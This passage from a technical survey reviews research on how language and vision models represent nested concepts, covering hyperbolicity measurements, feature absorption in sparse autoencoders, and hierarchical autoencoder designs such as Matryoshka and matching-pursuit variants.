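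Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied the four-point test to ten open models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families. For each prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens and measured the distances between their vectors. They report that the middle layers are far from tree-like and the last layer is closer to a tree. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the median scaled δ is about 0.995 in the middle layers and between 0.55 and 0.68 in the last. On programming problems, the last-layer value is 0.68 in the base model and 0.44 in the version specialised for code.

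These numbers cannot be correct under the published definition. By the triangle inequality, the largest of the three sums is at most the other two combined, so δ can never exceed half the largest distance. The scaled value is therefore at most 0.5, and at most 0.29 for the Euclidean distances that Yang and colleagues used. Some researchers double the value so that it runs from 0 to 1, as *Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering with Hyperbolic Representations* does, but the limit for Euclidean distances would then be 0.59, far below 0.995. The calculation must differ from the published formula, and until someone clarifies how, the comparison between layers is also uncertain. The study compares the tokens of a prompt, such as the symbols in a mathematics problem, so even correct values would not show whether the model places "bird" under "animal".

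*The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) measures curvature more directly by estimating the dimension and Ricci scalar curvature of the set of token vectors in GPT-2, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Scalar curvature describes how the volume around a point grows with distance, compared with flat space. Negative curvature would leave more room for branching, but identifying which tokens are on which branch would still require comparing the vectors with a hierarchy such as WordNet.

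## Nested concepts in sparse autoencoders

In the studies described so far, researchers chose concepts, usually from WordNet, and then looked for matching vectors. But researchers often don't know in advance which concepts a model uses. Their main tool for finding concepts without labels is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activation vectors as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Nested concepts cause a systematic error in this method. The dictionary vector for "animal" tends to be inactive on dogs, because a merged vector for "dog" can represent both concepts. Several groups have changed the autoencoder to prevent this, mostly by building in a hierarchy.

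### Reconstruction and sparsity

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of non-negative numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, which researchers call latents. The decoder stores a vector dᵢ for each latent and adds these vectors up, together with a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

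The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The decoder vectors usually have length 1, since otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the vectors. Some newer versions have no penalty and keep only the k largest latents. Training uses no labels, so researchers work out what a latent stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active.

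### Why the animal latent is inactive on dogs

Suppose any text about an animal contributes a unit vector a, and a text about a dog also contributes a unit vector d at right angles to a. The activation vector is then a for other animals and a + d for dogs. An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct both perfectly by storing either a and d, or a and the merged vector (a + d)/√2.

| Text | Separate: animal, dog | Sum | Merged: animal, dog | Sum |
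|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another animal | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| A dog | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

On dogs, the penalty is 2λ with separate latents and √2·λ with the merged one, so training favours merging. The encoder can do this by computing the animal latent as the inner product of x with a − d, which is 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. The animal latent then means "animal but not dog", even though its decoder vector is exactly a. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect feature absorption.

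The incentive to merge latents grows with the depth of the hierarchy. If organism, animal, mammal and dog each contribute a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, the sparsity penalty on a text about a dog is 4 with separate latents and 2 with a single merged latent. Keeping only the k largest latents creates a similar incentive, because merging leaves room for other latents among the k.

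Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was active in 25 per cent of the inputs and each of the others in 5 per cent. When all four were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. When the second could occur only together with the first, the autoencoder learned the merged solution, because merging reduces the average sum of the two latents slightly, from 0.30 to 0.27 at these frequencies.

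The independent features were not merged because two of them can occur in three combinations: the first alone, the second alone, or both. Two latents can reconstruct all three only if they keep the features separate. When one feature is nested in another, it never occurs without the other, so only two combinations remain and the latents can merge the features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that larger dictionaries have room for extra latents, so an autoencoder may merge independent features too, for example by learning "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

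Under Park and colleagues' theory, the merged vector is a sensible direction. If a is v(animal) and d is the increment from animal to dog, then a + d is v(dog). The separate dictionary contains d instead. The error is in when the animal latent activates, so comparing decoder vectors alone might miss it. The angles between learned vectors also depend on how the autoencoder represents the nested concepts. In this example, the vectors for "animal" and "dog" are 90 degrees apart in the separate dictionary and 45 degrees apart in the merged one, although both dictionaries describe the same activations.

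### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in real language models. The token "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent concept and "short" is the child. A token's first letter is easy to check, unlike whether it refers to an animal. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a later model than Gemma 2B, and compared the probe with the latents of sparse autoencoders published by Google DeepMind.

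In one autoencoder from layer 3, a single latent detected words starting with S fairly well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S-words it activates on with the share of its activations that are on S-words, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The "short" latent's vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. It was about five times as active, though, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

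Chanin and colleagues then prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and set the second latent to zero. The model's preference for S fell far more than when they zeroed any other latent. After they removed the S direction from the latent's vector, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. Gemma 2 2B therefore relied on the general direction to spell "short", which is good evidence that its activations contain both parent and child. However, the experiment covers only spelling and does not measure whether the two directions are at right angles.

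Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones and others trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Changing the size of the dictionary or the number of active latents did not solve the problem. Absorption matters most when a latent is used as a detector, for example of deception, because the latent may work on almost all the examples a researcher reads and still miss an arbitrary few.

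*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, extends the measurement to partial absorption, where a specific latent only partly replaces the general one, and to cases where several latents share that role. It uses pigs and mammals as an example to explain absorption but, like the earlier work, measures it with words' first letters. Most of the evidence on absorption in language models therefore comes from a hierarchy based on spelling, and the rates could be different for a hierarchy based on meaning, such as WordNet.

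### Small dictionaries inside large ones

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training objective. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has one list of latents but several reconstructions. The first uses only the first m₁ latents, the second uses the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up all the errors:

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖².

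In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the animal latent but not the dog latent. On a text about a dog, the squared error of the smallest reconstruction is ‖a + d‖² = 2 if the animal latent is inactive and ‖d‖² = 1 if it has the value 1. Leaving the animal latent inactive therefore adds 1 to the error, while merging saves only 0.59λ, and λ is usually far below 1. All the reconstructions use the same value of each latent, so the animal latent is also active in the full dictionary, and the dog latent only has to add d.

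Bussmann and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of 65,536 latents with four smaller dictionaries inside it, the smallest with 2,048. They compared it with BatchTopK, a standard design that keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs. The table shows the results for an average of 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
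| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka version greatly reduced absorption, but its reconstruction was two percentage points worse and it took about 50 per cent longer to train. It was also better at isolating single concepts, such as separating a person's gender from their profession. With a larger dictionary, most of its scores improved or stayed stable, whereas other designs often got worse.

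The effect appears with ordinary words in a small model trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "girl" and female names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", because a separate latent was active on that name instead. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents also had a specific latent for "Lily", but its general latent was still active on the name.

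The protection applies only when a dictionary includes the parent but not the child. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every reconstruction includes both, and merging them is again worthwhile. This may explain some of the remaining absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that the method does not fully solve the problem.

### Picking features one at a time

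Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead. An ordinary encoder computes all the latents at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses them one after another. It starts with the whole activation vector, finds the dictionary vector with the largest inner product, subtracts that vector's contribution and repeats the search on what is left. After each step, the remainder r satisfies

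d_j · r = 0,

where d_j is the vector just chosen. The next choice therefore tends to add something new. If a text about a dog has the vector 2a + d, the algorithm first chooses a, because the inner products with a and d are 2 and 1. It subtracts 2a and then chooses d.

This procedure does not rule out absorption. If the dictionary also contains the merged vector (2a + d)/√5, its inner product with the text is √5, or about 2.24, so the algorithm chooses it first and leaves no remainder. An activity penalty always favours merging, but this procedure removes that incentive when the encoder has enough steps for every concept in the text. Tests are therefore needed to determine whether the method finds the separate features.

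Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on an artificial tree with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. Two standard autoencoders absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative inner products that they did not have in the data. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the relations between siblings, but it too distorted those relations when the siblings were very similar.

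The distortion in the Matryoshka version probably comes from its smallest dictionary. Suppose every text about an animal concerns one of three equally common species, whose increments d₁, d₂ and d₃ are at right angles. The single vector that best reconstructs all three kinds of text points along their average, a + (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/3. The species latents then only supply the differences from that average. These differences add up to zero, so the cosine between any two of them is −0.5, compared with 0 for the original increments. The effect should be smaller if the parent often occurs without any of its children.

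The test measures what Costa and colleagues call conditional orthogonality, in which vectors from different levels are at right angles and vectors from the same level may overlap. They describe it as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' result. But in that result, v(animal) is at right angles to the increment v(dog) − v(animal), not to v(dog) itself, so the two agree only if each child's vector is its increment.

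Most of Costa and colleagues' work on trained models concerns vision. On four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than other encoders with the same number of active latents. The vectors it chose for a single input also overlapped less than those from other encoders, even though the vectors in its full dictionary overlapped more. The algorithm favors low overlap because it removes each chosen direction before choosing the next, so this result is weak evidence that the models themselves arrange concepts this way. Costa and colleagues present the method as a way to test an assumption about structure and do not claim that it is better in general.

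### A second autoencoder under each latent

The most direct remedy is to prevent a child latent from being active without its parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane et al., 2025) does this with a top level of ordinary latents, each with a small autoencoder attached. The one for "dog" runs only if "dog" is among the k largest top-level latents, and it then activates a single sublatent, such as "corgi". The reconstruction adds the two parts, following the idea that corgi equals dog plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

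A sublatent therefore cannot replace its own parent. But the top level could still learn a separate latent for corgis, and the dog latent could then be inactive on them. Muchane and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, computed on Wikipedia articles in many languages. On the first-letter test, absorption was lower than in a standard autoencoder and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew, but it did not disappear.

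The hierarchical autoencoder also had fewer duplicate latents for different languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each passage and its translations. English and French shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical autoencoder, compared with 3.1 in the standard one. The other five language pairs had similar gains. Reconstruction also improved, and one hierarchical autoencoder matched a standard one that needed four times as much computation.

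Part of the improvement in reconstruction is expected, because the attached autoencoders add capacity. In one version, each top-level latent has 16 sublatents, so there are 17 times as many latents as in the top level alone. Restricting when the sublatents can be active makes the comparison fairer, but Muchane and colleagues did not test their autoencoder against an equally large one whose extra latents were grouped without regard to meaning.

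The groups the network learned are only partly hierarchies in WordNet's sense. An airport latent had a sublatent for US airports, which are a kind of airport. But a marriage latent had sublatents for divorce and engagement, which are not kinds of marriage, and a Bay Area latent had one for Stanford, which is a place within the Bay Area. These groups look more like sets of words that occur in similar texts, as the co-occurrence theory would predict.

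The design also leaves out much of the geometry that inspired it. It does not require a parent's vector to be at right angles to the vectors its sublatents add, and it gives each set of 16 sublatents only four dimensions, while a simplex with 16 corners needs 15. Good results from this autoencoder therefore cannot support the claims about right angles and simplices.

The paper's results on unembedding vectors do give some support to whitening. For this smaller experiment, Muchane and colleagues used 186,032 tokens from Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary. With whitening, the autoencoder learned groups such as cities and US states. Without it, the latents had no coherent meaning. The researchers judged the latents by reading examples and did not measure their coherence. The result suggests that the ordinary dot product hides meaningful structure in these vectors, but the experiment did not test any particular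 angle.

### A hierarchy supplied in advance

The autoencoders above have to learn which concepts belong together. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) instead start from a known tree, such as WordNet, in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*. They aim to classify an image and list the concepts behind the answer. They take their vectors from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same space, and represent a class such as "cat" by the average vector of its images and a parent by the average of its children's vectors.

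The dictionary consists of increments. An image of a cat should then be close to

v(animal) + (v(mammal) − v(animal)) + (v(cat) − v(mammal)).

The search is a version of matching pursuit that moves down the tree. After selecting "animal", it searches only the children of "animal", so it cannot return both "animal" and "vehicle" for the same image. It keeps several candidate paths at once because a wrong choice at the top would otherwise make every later choice wrong.

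Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how many dimensions the ideal geometry needs. Suppose each parent has b children, which form a regular simplex, and the lowest concepts are L levels below the root. Hierarchical orthogonality gives one equation for each ancestor p of a child c,

v(c) · v(p) = ‖v(p)‖²,

and each equation removes one dimension from the space available to the child. At the lowest level there are L ancestors, which leaves d − L dimensions in a space of d. A regular simplex with b corners needs b − 1, and so

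d ≥ L + b − 1.

With L = 14 and a maximum b of 25 for WordNet, the formula gives 38 dimensions, far below CLIP's 768. The proof assumes that the root has a nonzero vector, but the method puts the root at the origin. The root's equation is then 0 = 0, so one dimension fewer is enough. This explains why the paper's drawing of a tree with L = 2 and b = 2 fits into a plane, although the formula gives three dimensions.

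The bound is so low because it covers only one path and one set of siblings at a time. Unlike the exact Pythagorean embedding, it does not require separate branches to point in different directions. Having more than 38 dimensions is therefore no evidence that a model contains the geometry.

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, two sets of labelled images, the method classified images about as accurately as other interpretable methods and was better at identifying the concepts along the correct path. On ImageNet, it was more accurate than all the other interpretable methods when there were only 25 training images per class. One reason may be that it needs only averages of image vectors, while some of the alternatives have to train a separate classifier for every concept.

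The concept scores need more caution because the same tree guides the search and defines the correct answer. If the method labels a cat as a dog, it still gets "animal" and "mammal" right because every path to "dog" passes through them. An unrestricted search lacks this advantage. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a simpler method that moves down the tree by choosing the nearest child at each level. Their own method identified more of the correct concepts, so the improvement came partly from keeping more candidate paths and not only from restricting the search to valid ones.

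They also report that increments in CLIP are nearly at right angles to their parents. But they define each parent as the average of its children, so the doubt about Shang and colleagues' right angles applies here too. Their control does not remove this doubt, because it uses random pairs of vectors instead of made-up parents. The random pairs had clearly higher cosines on ImageNet and clearly lower ones on CIFAR-100.

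### Whether the hierarchy is in the model or the method

If a method works better when it assumes a hierarchy, the model may contain one. If activations were not nested at all, letting each child latent activate only when its parent is active would exclude many useful combinations of latents, and reconstruction should get worse. The latents that Muchane and colleagues restricted in this way are still useful, which is some evidence that certain features in Gemma 2 2B occur mainly when others are present.

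This does not show that the model organises concepts as a tree. The Matryoshka objective, for instance, would also order features that are not nested. If "French" occurs in 20 per cent of texts and "chemistry" in 1 per cent, independently of each other, the smallest dictionary should contain "French" because including it reduces the error more. A latent's position in the dictionary therefore reflects how much it contributes to reconstruction, which depends on how often and how strongly it activates as well as how general it is.

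Interpretable latents do not prove that a model has learned the concepts either. Heap and colleagues, cited by Muchane and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders can appear to interpret transformers with random weights. The right angles discussed earlier also appeared in an untrained matrix. Training a hierarchical autoencoder on a transformer with random weights would show how many of the autoencoder's groups come from the input text and its own design.

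The spelling experiment is stronger evidence about the model because Chanin and colleagues intervened on the model's predictions and used an autoencoder with no built-in hierarchy. Researchers could run a similar experiment for WordNet by looking for a dog latent that has absorbed "animal", removing only the animal direction from it, and checking whether the model still treats the dog as an animal.

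One could test Nguyen and colleagues' method by keeping the shape of the tree and randomly reassigning the classes at its lowest level. The parents would still be averages of their children, so the angles would still be right angles on average, and the search would still follow valid paths. If accuracy with few images stayed the same, the method's advantage would come from averaging and a restricted search. If accuracy fell, the method would depend on CLIP placing classes near one another roughly as WordNet groups them.
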